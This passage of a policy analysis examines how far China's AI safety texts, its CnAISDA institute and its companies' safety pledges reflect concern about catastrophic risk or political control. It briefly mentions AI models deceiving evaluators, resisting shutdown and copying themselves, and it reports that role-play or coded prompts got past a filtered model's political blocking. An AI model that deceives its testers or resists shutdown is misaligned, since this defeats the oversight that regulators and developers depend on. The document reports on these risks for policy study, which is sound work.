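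TC260 included agent safety among its priorities for 2026, and in a report on agents it proposed eight new standards, six of them for the next one to two years. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes that report as mainly concerned with leaked data, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one agent to another, but also finds "some concern about loss of human control" in the proposed limits on agents' autonomy. In November AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) gathered reports, which gave no timetable, of planned legislation and a much wider set of standards, partly aimed at AI that escapes human control.

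By early December 2026 China therefore had compulsory rules on political content and labelling, and a ban on AI partners for minors. No binding rule appears to require developers to test whether their models can copy themselves, deceive evaluators or help someone build a weapon. One reason may be technical, since a regulator cannot enforce a test that has not been designed. An official at a CAC data centre told CCTV News in September that regular professional testing of safety guardrails, polluted training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components still had to be developed. This explanation will weaken with time, especially as foreign institutes already run many such tests.

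### What a text for Chinese readers is worth

Sheehan and Singer asked whether TC260 wrote version 2.0 mainly for foreign or domestic readers. They argued that readers should treat it as diplomacy if it was written for foreigners, but that it is much more likely to reflect what Chinese experts think and what regulators will do if it was written for a domestic audience.

They concluded that the framework's main audience was domestic. The first edition had led to Chinese technical standards. The CAC launched the second at its annual Cybersecurity Week, an event for the Chinese public, rather than at the UN General Assembly the following week, where China presented a vague plan to spread the use of AI. Version 3.0 fits this pattern, since TC260 released it at the opening of Cybersecurity Week in Jinan.

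TC260 also has a domestic reason not to exaggerate. If it warned Chinese regulators that AI might escape control but didn't believe this, the regulators might impose tests and delays on an industry that the government badly wants to grow. The framework's warnings are therefore better evidence of sincerity than similar words at a summit.

However, the intended audience is also foreign. All three editions have an official English version, which version 3.0 includes in the same document as the Chinese. TC260 said it wrote version 1.0 to implement Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and to build consensus among governments. Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, told China Daily that version 2.0 aligned China further with international norms and offered a "China solution" for governing AI. In a Chinese explainer that Sheehan and Singer cite, he also called the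 attention to existential risks one of the most important changes. He evidently saw no conflict between the text's diplomatic use and its content.

Another, more mundane explanation is that specialists tend to copy one another. By 2026 any competent survey of AI risk would have mentioned models that cheat on tests or resist shutdown, because researchers had been reporting such cases for some time. TC260's experts could have included these cases simply to keep up with their field. That would not make the experts insincere, but the passages would be weak evidence of how worried they are.

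The practical details are harder to dismiss this way. A drafter who wanted only to sound responsible would not need to propose that developers remove weapons knowledge from training data, which takes work and may reduce performance in chemistry and biology, or to admit that the safeguards on open-weight models are easy to strip away. On balance, the framework seems to be moderate evidence that the experts who advise Chinese regulators take loss of control seriously. It is much weaker evidence about Party leaders, who did not write it and have not made anyone follow it.

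Other texts are more closely tied to the leadership. The preface to version 3.0 repeats a formula that Xi used in Shanghai in July, to "strengthen awareness of risk and ensure safety and controllability". *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (2026), an opinion article published in People's Daily on 1 December, opens with the same formula. It describes safety and controllability as an increasingly important precondition for the high-quality development of AI, which makes safety a means to growth.

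On 16 November, an article in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, went further, warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. The article weakens the suggestion that only technical advisers hold such fears, because the journal's readers are Party officials. However, it does not call for slower development, and some may read it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy.

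### The security minister's list

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI in a magazine affiliated with the CAC on 13 September 2026, the day before TC260 released version 3.0. His ministry catches foreign spies and protects the Party from political threats inside China. Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026) summarises the essay's aim as better AI governance within a modernised national security system.

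Chen sorts the dangers into six categories, which JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) sets out at length. The first is political security. He writes that more than 500 million people in China were using AI products by June, and that "hostile forces" can now produce faked video, rumours and automated accounts cheaply and in bulk. He sees this as a direct threat to China's political system and ideology. Lee cites the essay's example of a convincing fake of a senior leader that spreads quickly and causes unrest.

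Chen's second category is cyberattacks. He names two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs that attackers can find software flaws on an industrial scale. The third is espionage, in which he includes Chinese users typing sensitive information into foreign chatbots, and the fourth is the technological monopoly of countries that restrict exports. The fifth is damage to social governance from opaque algorithms, poisoned data and laws that lag behind the technology. The last is the transformation of warfare, for which he cites the use of AI in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

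None of the six headings is about an AI that resists its own operators. Most of Chen's examples involve a foreign government or some other enemy using AI against China, whereas TC260's most alarming passages describe dangers that could arise without an enemy. The two lists still share a good deal, including automated cyberattacks and resentment of export controls. Chen also agrees with TC260 that China should not hold back, writing that the country must seize the initiative as well as guard against the risks.

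Chen's essay is good evidence of what his ministry will work on and weaker evidence of what Chinese leaders fear most. A minister of state security would be expected to write about spies and subversion whatever he thought of loss of control, so the essay doesn't show that the security apparatus cares about the Party and leaves runaway AI to the engineers. The omission of loss of control from his headings still matters somewhat, because Chen is a minister and TC260 is a standards committee. If it were a leading concern at the top, one might have expected him to give it at least one of his six headings.

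### Control and speed

Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American organisation concerned with technological competition, treats Chen's essay as the clearest evidence for the political-control reading. She argues that Americans debate how fast AI should advance relative to people's ability to test and secure it, while the main Chinese debate is about how to weigh speed against control. Party leaders want AI to spread quickly through the economy but worry that it will weaken their command over information, data and social order.

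This would explain why Chen describes many dangers but does not propose slowing down. His remedies are stronger Party leadership, tighter management of data and online information, better monitoring and more Chinese technology. Lee says Chen treats security as the political condition that allows development to continue. On this view, a Chinese official can be sincere about AI *anquan* and still have no interest in the American debate about pausing.

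Lee finds the same division in the bureaucracy. The security ministry and the CAC favor control, while the state planning agency and the industry ministry favor speed. People who work mainly on frontier risk are in the science ministry, universities and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and she thinks they have far less authority. She admits that the camps overlap, since the CAC also supervises TC260. This weakens her argument more than she allows, because it means the most detailed official warnings about loss of control came from within the control camp.

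Alex Colville of the China Media Project concludes that *anquan* in practice chiefly means political security, because that is where companies have to put their effort. He relies on China's pre-launch standards for AI models, which took effect in November 2025. Companies must update the required bank of test questions at least once a month and cover every language their service supports. Ten of the 17 companies that signed a Chinese AI safety pledge in December 2024 had also helped write these standards, which suggests to him that they understood the pledge in the same way.

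In 2025 the China Media Project asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and praised the government's protection of ethnic cultures. Alibaba's Qwen3 suggested some, along with government-sponsored programmes and a reminder about national unity. Zhipu's model also denied that Taiwan had ever democratized. The test was small and informal, but it confirms that the political rules change how the models behave. No comparable test has shown that TC260's guidance on loss of control does so.

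Some Western researchers count AI that helps an authoritarian government manipulate information among the catastrophic risks. If they are right, Colville's argument implies that a Chinese model may be more dangerous because it passes its *anquan* tests perfectly, and that helping China improve its testing would not always make the world safer.

Censorship also affects the evidence. Yaqiu Wang's *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (2026) attributes the quietness of the debate to "control, not consent". If that is right, the lack of public alarm in China is weak evidence of whether people there are worried, and the government faces hardly any public pressure to turn its warnings into rules or to keep the rules it makes.

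The political-control argument is weakest where it infers what China's leaders fear from what China enforces. The Party has censored media for decades, so it already had the staff and the list of banned topics when chatbots arrived. Writing political test questions is also much easier than finding out whether a model is hiding its abilities. Binding rules on content would therefore probably come first even if leaders feared political content and dangerous capabilities equally. But the longer China keeps adding content rules without adding rules for frontier models, the less this head start explains the gap.

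A 2024 interview on the China Media Project's own website gives another reason for caution. Colville's guest said that Chinese leaders had come to see AI governance as a question of national power, and no longer mainly as a matter of managing public opinion, which they could leave to the CAC.

### Where the two fears meet

Sheehan and Singer show how fear for the regime overlaps with fear of uncontrolled AI when they list, among the Party's worries, that AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control". Similarly, a commentary on the CAC's website by Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which China Daily (2025) reported, says that the framework protects national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity, evidently without seeing a need to choose between them.

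The overlap is clearest in testing. The CAC's political controls depend on asking a model thousands of questions before launch and trusting that it will answer the public in the same way. A model that recognises a test and changes its behaviour would defeat this system, whether it was hiding an ability to hack or a tendency to discuss Tiananmen. Even a censor unconcerned about human extinction therefore has a professional reason to worry about models that deceive their evaluators, and would want a reliable way to shut a model down.

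For the same reason, TC260's passages on deception and shutdown do little to distinguish sincere concern from political control. Its warnings about weapons are more useful, because information control does not explain them. A model can follow the party line on Taiwan and still help a terrorist make a pathogen. Ordinary public security does explain why TC260 wants weapons knowledge removed from training data, but a government can want public security without any special fear of superhuman AI. Of the risks TC260 lists, recursive self-improvement has the least to do with censorship, but so far TC260 has asked for little more than vigilance about it.

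The two motives have different implications for AI that reliably obeys the Party. When Xi calls for AI to remain under human control, Lee asks whose control he means. A surveillance system or an autonomous weapon that follows every order from Beijing satisfies the Party's need for control but may still be a grave danger to everyone else. Fear for the regime gives China a reason to work with other governments to prevent AI from escaping its operators' control, but not to limit what those operators do with it. That fear might also discourage officials from telling foreigners about an accident that embarrassed the Party.

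This partial overlap could still support an agreement. Self-preservation is a lasting motive, probably more so than concern for humanity in general. A negotiator who wants Beijing to keep its models interruptible can appeal to self-preservation without knowing what Chinese leaders really think about extinction.

### Seventy per cent by 2027

How much the Chinese government would give up for safety is a separate question. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, launched the "AI+" initiative to spread AI throughout the economy and public life. Lee reports that the initiative aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and new kinds of smart devices by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Local officials have their own incentives to build computing centres and show that people are using AI.

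TC260 also singled out agents for new warnings in 2026. One part of the state is pushing agents into most of the economy while another warns that they may exceed their permissions and attack computer networks. Officials would probably answer that good safety rules make rapid adoption possible. In *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, compares AI development to a flywheel in which innovation and use drive each other. It says that only a "safety core" built into the wheel will make growth sustainable. In the same report, CAICT admits that defences against AI risks are still exploratory and that the risks are becoming harder to test for.

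The targets show that adoption is a high priority, but they are weaker evidence about how China views catastrophic risk, because they measure how many people use AI and set no goal for how capable the best models should become. An agent that books trains for half a billion people may cause widespread fraud and confusion without coming close to escaping human control. A government that feared only the most powerful systems could promote such an agent and restrict research on self-improving models without contradicting itself. China has promoted such agents but has so far introduced no binding restrictions on that research.

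Wide adoption can also make later restraint harder, because a regulator who withdraws a dangerous model would disrupt the hospitals, factories and government offices that have come to depend on its agents. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China gave more weight to the opportunities of development than to the risks "in both rhetoric and practice", and nothing in version 3.0 or the "AI+" plan contradicts that judgment.

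The timetables make it fairly clear that adoption takes priority over agent standards. The State Council has set a dated target of 70 per cent adoption for agents and smart devices, while TC260 expects to produce its six most urgent agent standards over one to two years from 2026. If both keep to schedule, adoption could pass 70 per cent before some of the standards for testing and securing agents exist.

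## China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, Britain and the United States announced new government bodies to work out how to test AI models for dangers such as hiding their abilities or helping someone make a weapon. Regulators need such tests before they can stop dangerous models. China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), followed fifteen months later. Some of China's most eminent AI scientists backed it, but it started with no apparent staff or budget of its own and did no testing.

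### What the other institutes do

The British institute began with about £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. They test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice launch a cyberattack. They also research topics such as "safety cases", in which a developer sets out why its system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The institute is part of the government, so it can take its findings straight to ministers. It also works with its foreign counterparts.

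Later institutes are often more modest. Canada, France and India each shared the work among existing organisations instead of creating a new one. The focus had changed too. When France and India announced their institutes in January 2025, neither mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). This Carnegie Endowment study remains the fullest account of CnAISDA.

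### The road to Paris

China took part in the early AI summits but was not a member of the network of institutes that grew out of them. The network's ten members, among them Kenya, Singapore and the European Union, first met in San Francisco in November 2024, and some Chinese experts joined individual sessions. *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), from Stanford University's DigiChina project, collects observers' guesses at the time about why China was not a member. Chinese bureaucrats may have been slow, the organisers may have wanted only like-minded countries, or officials in Beijing may have feared founding an institute and then not being invited. DigiChina thought that having no institute had helped to keep China out of important technical work.

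Chinese experts had been thinking about an institute for some months. When Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns on AI risk, raised the idea at a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed it. A month later the Third Plenum called for a system to supervise AI *anquan*. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then rushed to set up their own institutions, and websites appeared that purported to represent a Chinese institute. Zeng Yi, who had warned the UN Security Council about extinction, announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June. In September he showed a slide at the UN bearing a name almost identical to the one CnAISDA later took in Chinese.

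As the San Francisco meeting opened, Elmgren and Guest were still asking *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* Their longer report, *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (2024), identified five bodies that already did parts of an institute's work. Four of them, or their parent institutions, later founded CnAISDA. The fifth, TC260, stayed outside, so the new association lacked the committee whose texts Chinese regulators are most likely to turn into rules.

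CnAISDA launched on 11 February 2025 at an official side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Xue Lan, who chaired the event, said that the association was China's equivalent of an AI safety institute and would represent China in dealings with the other institutes. Paris suited that role because the people CnAISDA wanted to meet were already there. Xue also presented the association as a way to carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, according to *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), published by the Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), which Xue heads at Tsinghua University.

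The government kept a lower profile than the scholars, who did most of the talking about safety. Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing led the official delegation as Xi's special envoy, but Geopolitechs' *notes from the paris ai action summit*, by someone who attended several side events, describes the delegation as quite low-key.

They had also arrived just as Washington was losing interest. China had built a body to join a conversation that one of its two founders, the United States, was partly leaving. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, and the director of the American institute resigned soon after Trump took office. That June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, though it kept many of its functions.

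### Members, money and legal status

CnAISDA has eight founding members. Tsinghua University is the hub, and the association's address and telephone number are there. Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, where Zeng works, are also members, as are three research organisations that work on advanced AI: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. The last two members, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), belong to the industry ministry. CCID coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the national semiconductor association, and also does work for the arms industry.

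Unlike the others, CCID has little connection with AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support, as it does for industry associations, or may be there to argue for development against those who prioritize safety.

Yao and Xue were the leading figures at CnAISDA's launch. Its main public champion was Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs who now runs Tsinghua's centre for international security, although she did not appear on the association's website. Nobody had the title of director. The website listed ten "experts" but not their roles in the association.

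CnAISDA's legal status is just as vague. DigiChina found no clear sign that CnAISDA was a government office, though the state supervises all its members and directly runs some of them. Fu said only that the founders had government support, which could mean anything from an instruction to informal approval. Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, was the first official to confirm this support publicly. He did so in Shanghai in July 2025, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025).

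The table compares CnAISDA at its launch with the British institute.

| Task | British institute | CnAISDA at launch | Chinese bodies already doing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test frontier models | Yes, for cyber and biological dangers among others | No | CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence |
| Do safety research | Yes, with its own staff | No staff of its own | The same three, and the universities |
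| Help write standards | Yes | Proposed international cooperation | CAICT, TC260 |
| Advise the government | Yes, from inside it | Through its members' existing contacts | Xue and other scholars on official committees |
| Deal with foreign institutes | Yes | Yes, its main job | I-AIIG and several others |

Chinese institutions were therefore already doing most of what a safety institute does. CnAISDA gave foreigners a single point of contact, so a British official who wants to compare test methods with China doesn't have to guess which of half a dozen bodies to approach. But CnAISDA required very little of Chinese developers.

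### The Carnegie argument

Singer and colleagues drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents. They argue that CnAISDA's founders are sincerely worried about catastrophic risk, that the government probably backed them mainly for diplomatic reasons, and that the founders may nonetheless be influencing the government. The evidence is weaker for each successive claim.

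There is good evidence that the founders are worried. Fu led work on principles in 2019 that included keeping AI safe and controllable, and Xue's committee produced its ethical norms in 2021, both before there was a foreign safety institute to imitate. In 2024 Yao gave a warning that was awkward to give in front of a government that wants AI used throughout industry. He told a Shanghai conference, where Premier Li Qiang also spoke, that AI was like a new species far more powerful than humans and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

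The text the founders handed out in Paris is also evidence that they are sincere. In it, they proposed early warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". France and India had just founded institutes without raising loss of control, so a group that only wanted to fit in could have left these risks out. The Chinese version refers to the same risks but mentions only early warning, without thresholds.

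Yao has continued this work since. In April 2026 he and Zhang Yaqin, another Tsinghua scientist, met Western colleagues in London and signed a statement on AI-driven attacks. According to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤：防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), the signatories warned that people with limited technical skill and no state backing might be able to use some state-level cyberattack methods within a year.

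This evidence is about a handful of people, not every member institution. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank, almost certainly CAICT, acknowledges the risk of losing control of very advanced AI. The think tank ranks that risk as a medium-to-low priority because it considers this unlikely to happen soon, a view Yao presumably does not share.

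The government's motive is harder to establish, and Singer and colleagues infer it largely from CnAISDA's design and from what Chinese leaders were doing at the time. The founders launched CnAISDA abroad, with a website only in English and no power over Chinese companies. The leadership was celebrating DeepSeek, whose low-cost, capable model had shaken stock markets in January. DeepSeek's head had met both Xi and Li. A government chiefly worried about dangerous models would more naturally have started by testing Chinese ones.

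The study also cites the name, which puts "safety" first in English and "development" first in Chinese. This is suggestive, but I-AIIG's English account of the launch uses both orders, so some of the difference may be due to carelessness.

The design also has innocent explanations. A coalition spared the government from choosing between several institutions that all wanted the role, and Canada and France had done the same without anyone doubting their motives. New bodies also tend to start small. CnAISDA was four months old when the study appeared, so its lack of staff was weaker evidence of the government's intentions than it would be after two years. Still, the diplomatic explanation seems more likely, mainly because it accounts for both what the government supported and what it left out.

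Singer and colleagues base their claim that the experts may be changing leaders' minds on events in the spring of 2025. In March, China's ambassador in Washington compared AI to Pandora's box. In April, the Politburo held only its second study session on AI, and the official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. They see this as a sign that regulation may follow and that CnAISDA's experts may have a part in it.

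These events show that leaders were hearing about the danger, but not that they heard about it from CnAISDA. Zheng Nanning, the scientist who briefed the Politburo, is from Xi'an Jiaotong University, which is not a CnAISDA member. In Shanghai that July, he warned that an AI in charge of its own training could develop beyond what humans can predict or control, so the Politburo may have heard a message similar to CnAISDA's from him. A better example of influence is the clause about keeping AI under human control, which passed from Xue's committee to Xi, but that happened before CnAISDA existed.

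### The assessment of October 2025

Elmgren, Singer and Guest were a little more sceptical when they returned to the subject in an October 2025 article for AI Frontiers. Eight months after the launch, CnAISDA still had no dedicated staff, budget or Chinese-language website. Many observers had read the Third Plenum's promise of a supervision system as a hint that China would create a body to test frontier models, but so far it had created a platform for meeting foreigners instead.

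The US government had made those meetings harder in March 2025, when it put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, which bars American organisations from trading with the academy or transferring technology to it. The listing does not forbid conversations about safety, but it is unclear when a technical conversation about AI becomes a transfer of technology, so cautious American researchers may well stay away.

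The most encouraging work came from a CnAISDA member, the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It had worked with Concordia AI on a framework for managing severe risks, and the two had evaluated 18 leading models for dangers such as deception and self-replication. The laboratory also used testing software from the British institute. AI Frontiers called this a promising signal but warned against confusing progress with a high level of effort, since China's safety work remained far less mature than America's. It said the "truest test" of CnAISDA would be whether it could help move China from talking about frontier risks to reducing them.

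### Sincere experts and a strategic sponsor

The Carnegie study is most useful for separating two questions that people usually treat as one, whether the scientists behind CnAISDA are sincere about safety and whether the state is. Yao could fear human extinction while the official who approved CnAISDA wants only a role in international AI discussions. Both could still support it, because the scientists get a platform and the official gets representatives whom foreigners already respect.

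Even a sponsor with purely diplomatic motives would have good reason to choose sincere experts, because foreign scientists who have worried about AI for years would soon notice if their Chinese counterparts were reciting a script. Meeting Yao may therefore convince a visitor that he is sincere, but it reveals very little about whether the State Council is.

The distinction also counts against the cynics. Even if the government backed CnAISDA to improve its image, that is no reason to ignore what the scientists say about the risks. A government with diplomatic motives may also be easier to persuade than one with none. Foreign institutes want test results and methods, so the scientists can tell officials that China will need real testing at home if it wants foreigners to keep taking it seriously. There is no public record of anyone in Beijing making this argument, but it is the most plausible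 way for a body founded for show to become useful.

Influence can also run the other way. In a newspaper article about the launch, Fu argued for the safety of open-source AI, China's speciality. She disagreed with Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist, who has warned that releasing powerful models openly could lead to catastrophe. She conceded that such models may be easier to misuse but said that openness helps people find problems. She may well believe this, as many Western researchers do, but it is also what Chinese companies would have wanted her to say. Her position is hard to reconcile with the text from Paris, which calls for the world to be able to curb the spread of dangerous models, because nobody can do that once the weights are public.

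If the government funded or authorized something that the experts want and that diplomacy doesn't require, that would show that the experts had influenced the government. Examples would be a budget for tests whose results never appear at a foreign conference, or a legal right to examine a model from Alibaba or DeepSeek before its release. The evidence would be stronger still if a bad result delayed the release. A Chinese-language website would count as weak evidence, because it would suggest that somebody wanted Chinese engineers to read it. Warmer official language would not be enough.

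There would also need to be evidence that the idea came from the experts. General phrases about safe and controllable AI are too common to trace to a source. A more specific proposal, such as the warning thresholds from Paris, would be easier to trace if it later appeared in a binding Chinese standard.

### The record since the launch

CnAISDA's first major public activity after Paris came in July 2025, when it organised a three-hour session on development and safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. No previous conference in the series had explicitly devoted a main session to AI safety. At the session, Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Concordia AI considered the warning significant because of CAICT's role in testing and standards. The organisers also released a revised set of company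 safety commitments.

The next global summit was held in New Delhi in February 2026. IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that the Chinese delegation was smaller and quieter than in Paris. (IAPS is the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank where Guest works.) I-AIIG (2026) lists a vice-minister of science, other officials and two Tsinghua researchers among the Chinese participants, but does not mention CnAISDA, even though its main job was to represent China abroad. This may mean little, because the summit coincided with the Chinese New Year and the final declaration left out frontier AI.

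Smaller contacts continued. In March 2026 CnAISDA experts joined a meeting at Tsinghua with the Safe AI Forum, which organises the dialogues between Yao and his Western colleagues. I-AIIG reports that the visitors presented research on international agreements about extreme AI risks and how to check that countries comply. On 1 July a Tsinghua delegation introduced CnAISDA to an AI research institute in Berlin, this time describing it as a research network.

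At the 2026 Shanghai conference, CnAISDA held a closed-door evening meeting on frontier AI and critical infrastructure. More than 70 people attended, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States, India and Singapore, and science officials from foreign embassies. According to I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), Yao named three kinds of risk: misuse, loss of control over long tasks and the erosion of human thinking. He also described his Tsinghua team's progress in automating safety tests. A researcher from the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a scale for rating how well an organisation manages AI safety. A closed-door meeting is probably a better place to compare test methods than a main session, though it brings less prestige.

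CnAISDA's members produced the work presented that evening. The association does not appear to have published a model evaluation, a research programme or a budget of its own, but its members have done more. CAICT has invited companies to register for its 2026 safety assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The think tank that ranked loss of control so low has also tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

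Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology who attended the conference, thinks foreigners who kept asking where China's safety institute was may have been asking the wrong question. In Graylin, Triolo and colleagues' *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, he describes a network in which Shanghai builds much of the testing machinery while Beijing works out which risks to test for and why. China often governs important technologies through overlapping bodies, with no single agency in charge. On this view, CnAISDA's empty offices matter less than the growing skill of its members.

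Triolo has a point about skill, but he also notes that the Shanghai AI Laboratory builds frontier models itself, so it would be judging its competitors. He found little public evidence that it can demand access to another company's model before release, or that its findings automatically affect whether regulators approve one. Britain's institute has also relied heavily on companies' cooperation, so the lack of legal power does not by itself show a lack of concern. Still, the experts have not yet obtained that power, which would be the largest concession from their sponsor.

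Alvin Wang Graylin gave a gloomier account in the same collection after visiting Shanghai. His contacts close to the regulators said that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. Loss of control was largely absent from the companies' priorities, though some safety institutions were paying it more attention. The two accounts are compatible, since the people who test models have become better at it while those who approve models still ask mostly about security and control of information.

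The clearest change is in the leaders' language. Triolo reports that a leading AI safety researcher joked that Xi's remarks on safety at the conference "could have been written by me". If the experts helped shape those remarks, that is a real achievement. But Xi was speaking to an international audience, so diplomacy could also explain the remarks.

Other bodies may now take over some of CnAISDA's diplomatic work. Geopolitechs predicted in 2025 that the planned world AI organisation would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance abroad. That organisation was founded two days before the evening meeting in Shanghai, where CnAISDA's hosts still described CnAISDA as representing China. China also talks directly with other governments, and has held an official dialogue on AI with Britain, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*. In September 2026 the US treasury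 secretary, Scott Bessent, and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York, where the two sides discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

If these channels make CnAISDA less useful for diplomacy, the government will have to decide whether to let it decline or give it domestic work. Funding testing at that point would be much better evidence of concern about safety than the launch in Paris, because it would bring less prestige.

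## Chinese companies' safety pledges and their conduct

China apparently has no binding rule on testing for catastrophic risks, so the companies that build its models largely decide for themselves how much to test and how much to disclose. Most of the large companies have signed promises on testing and disclosure, but until autumn 2026 very few had published anything that would let an outsider check whether they were keeping them.

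### What the companies promised

The earliest and strictest safety pledge by a Chinese company came in May 2024, when the Beijing start-up Zhipu, now also known as Z.AI, joined 15 foreign organisations in signing the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Signatories agreed to define thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit the following February. Zhipu was the only Chinese signatory, although Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, reports that the organisers had also approached other Chinese companies.

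In December 2024, 17 companies signed a domestic pledge, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The alliance works under the industry ministry's guidance, and CAICT provides its secretariat. The signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Zhipu, DeepSeek and the state-owned telecom operator China Mobile, but not Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. In July 2025 in Shanghai, CAICT and its partners released a revised version, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) reports that five companies that had not signed the first version signed this one.

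All three texts promise "red-teaming", which means attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses. They differ more on what happens next.

| | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 | China, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Red-teaming by insiders and outsiders for severe and novel threats | Red-teaming before each release or update, with priority for uses such as education, health care, finance and law | The same |
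| Thresholds for stopping | Defined thresholds for intolerable risk, and no development or deployment if risks stay above them | "Realistic" risk baselines, with no promise to stop | The same |
| Disclosure | A published safety framework, and fuller details for governments where publication would be harmful | Public information about safety measures and about a model's abilities, limits and risks | The same |
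| Frontier risks | Severe risks in general | Research on bias and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots | Assessment and prevention of misuse in "high-risk scenarios" |
| Model weights | Security for unreleased weights | "Appropriate" safety measures for open-source releases | The same |

Signing the Seoul text constrains a company slightly, because anyone can compare its conduct with the thresholds it publishes. Companies that sign the Chinese text have to set a risk baseline, but they don't have to publish it or hold back a model that exceeds it. A company could arguably keep every promise in the Chinese text and still release a model it knew to be dangerous, provided it had tested the model, taken some precautions and mentioned the risk in the documentation.

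CAICT presented the 2025 revision as an advance on frontier risk, and the revision did add a clause on misuse. But it also removed the reference to "uncontrollable elements", the signatories' only promise to look into AI that people cannot control. This may have been only an edit to tidy a long sentence, but it came two months before TC260 made preventing loss of control a principle of its own framework. The industry's pledges and the state's guidance therefore do not seem to have followed a shared plan.

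The revision also describes self-discipline as a key to winning "the trust of the international community" in its English version, where the Chinese version has the trust of society (社会信任). The drafters evidently knew that foreigners would read the English, but the promises are nearly identical in both languages, so the difference is only slight evidence for the diplomatic reading.

### Singer's convergence and Colville's objection

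Singer saw the December pledge as part of "a surprising consensus" among leading developers in both countries. Because some of its wording is identical to the Seoul text, he concludes that Seoul directly inspired it. He also thinks the pledge fits a pattern in which Chinese institutions launch a domestic version of an international idea before they join the international one, because an idea with Chinese roots has more legitimacy at home. For example, Xi launched his Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before China signed the Bletchley declaration.

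Singer also expected the pledge to have consequences. In 2019 and 2020, working groups in the same alliance, led by CAICT officials, produced recommendations and an industry pledge that later formed the basis of binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. So a voluntary text from this alliance can be an early draft of regulation. China still has no binding rule on frontier risk two years after the 2024 pledge, but the earlier rules also took a couple of years or more.

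Alex Colville, writing for the China Media Project, used the same pledge as his main example of imagined agreement. He was replying in part to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who had written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". Colville argued that the Party's long-term aim of using AI for national strength, with its own political goals at the centre, seriously constrains what Chinese companies and scientists can do. The CAC's pre-launch standards, which include political test questions, also call for red-teaming. The CAC had been preparing them since at least February 2024, so Colville thinks the signatories knew in December what the state would mean by a safety test.

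Huawei's conduct supports him. According to Business Today (2025), the company used 1,000 of its own AI chips to retrain DeepSeek's open R1 model into a "safe" version meant to avoid politically sensitive discussion as well as toxic speech and illegal activity. Huawei said the new model blocked political content nearly every time in ordinary use, but only about 40 per cent of the time when users tried role-play or coded prompts. Nine months after signing the pledge, Huawei was advertising the blocking of political content as part of safety.

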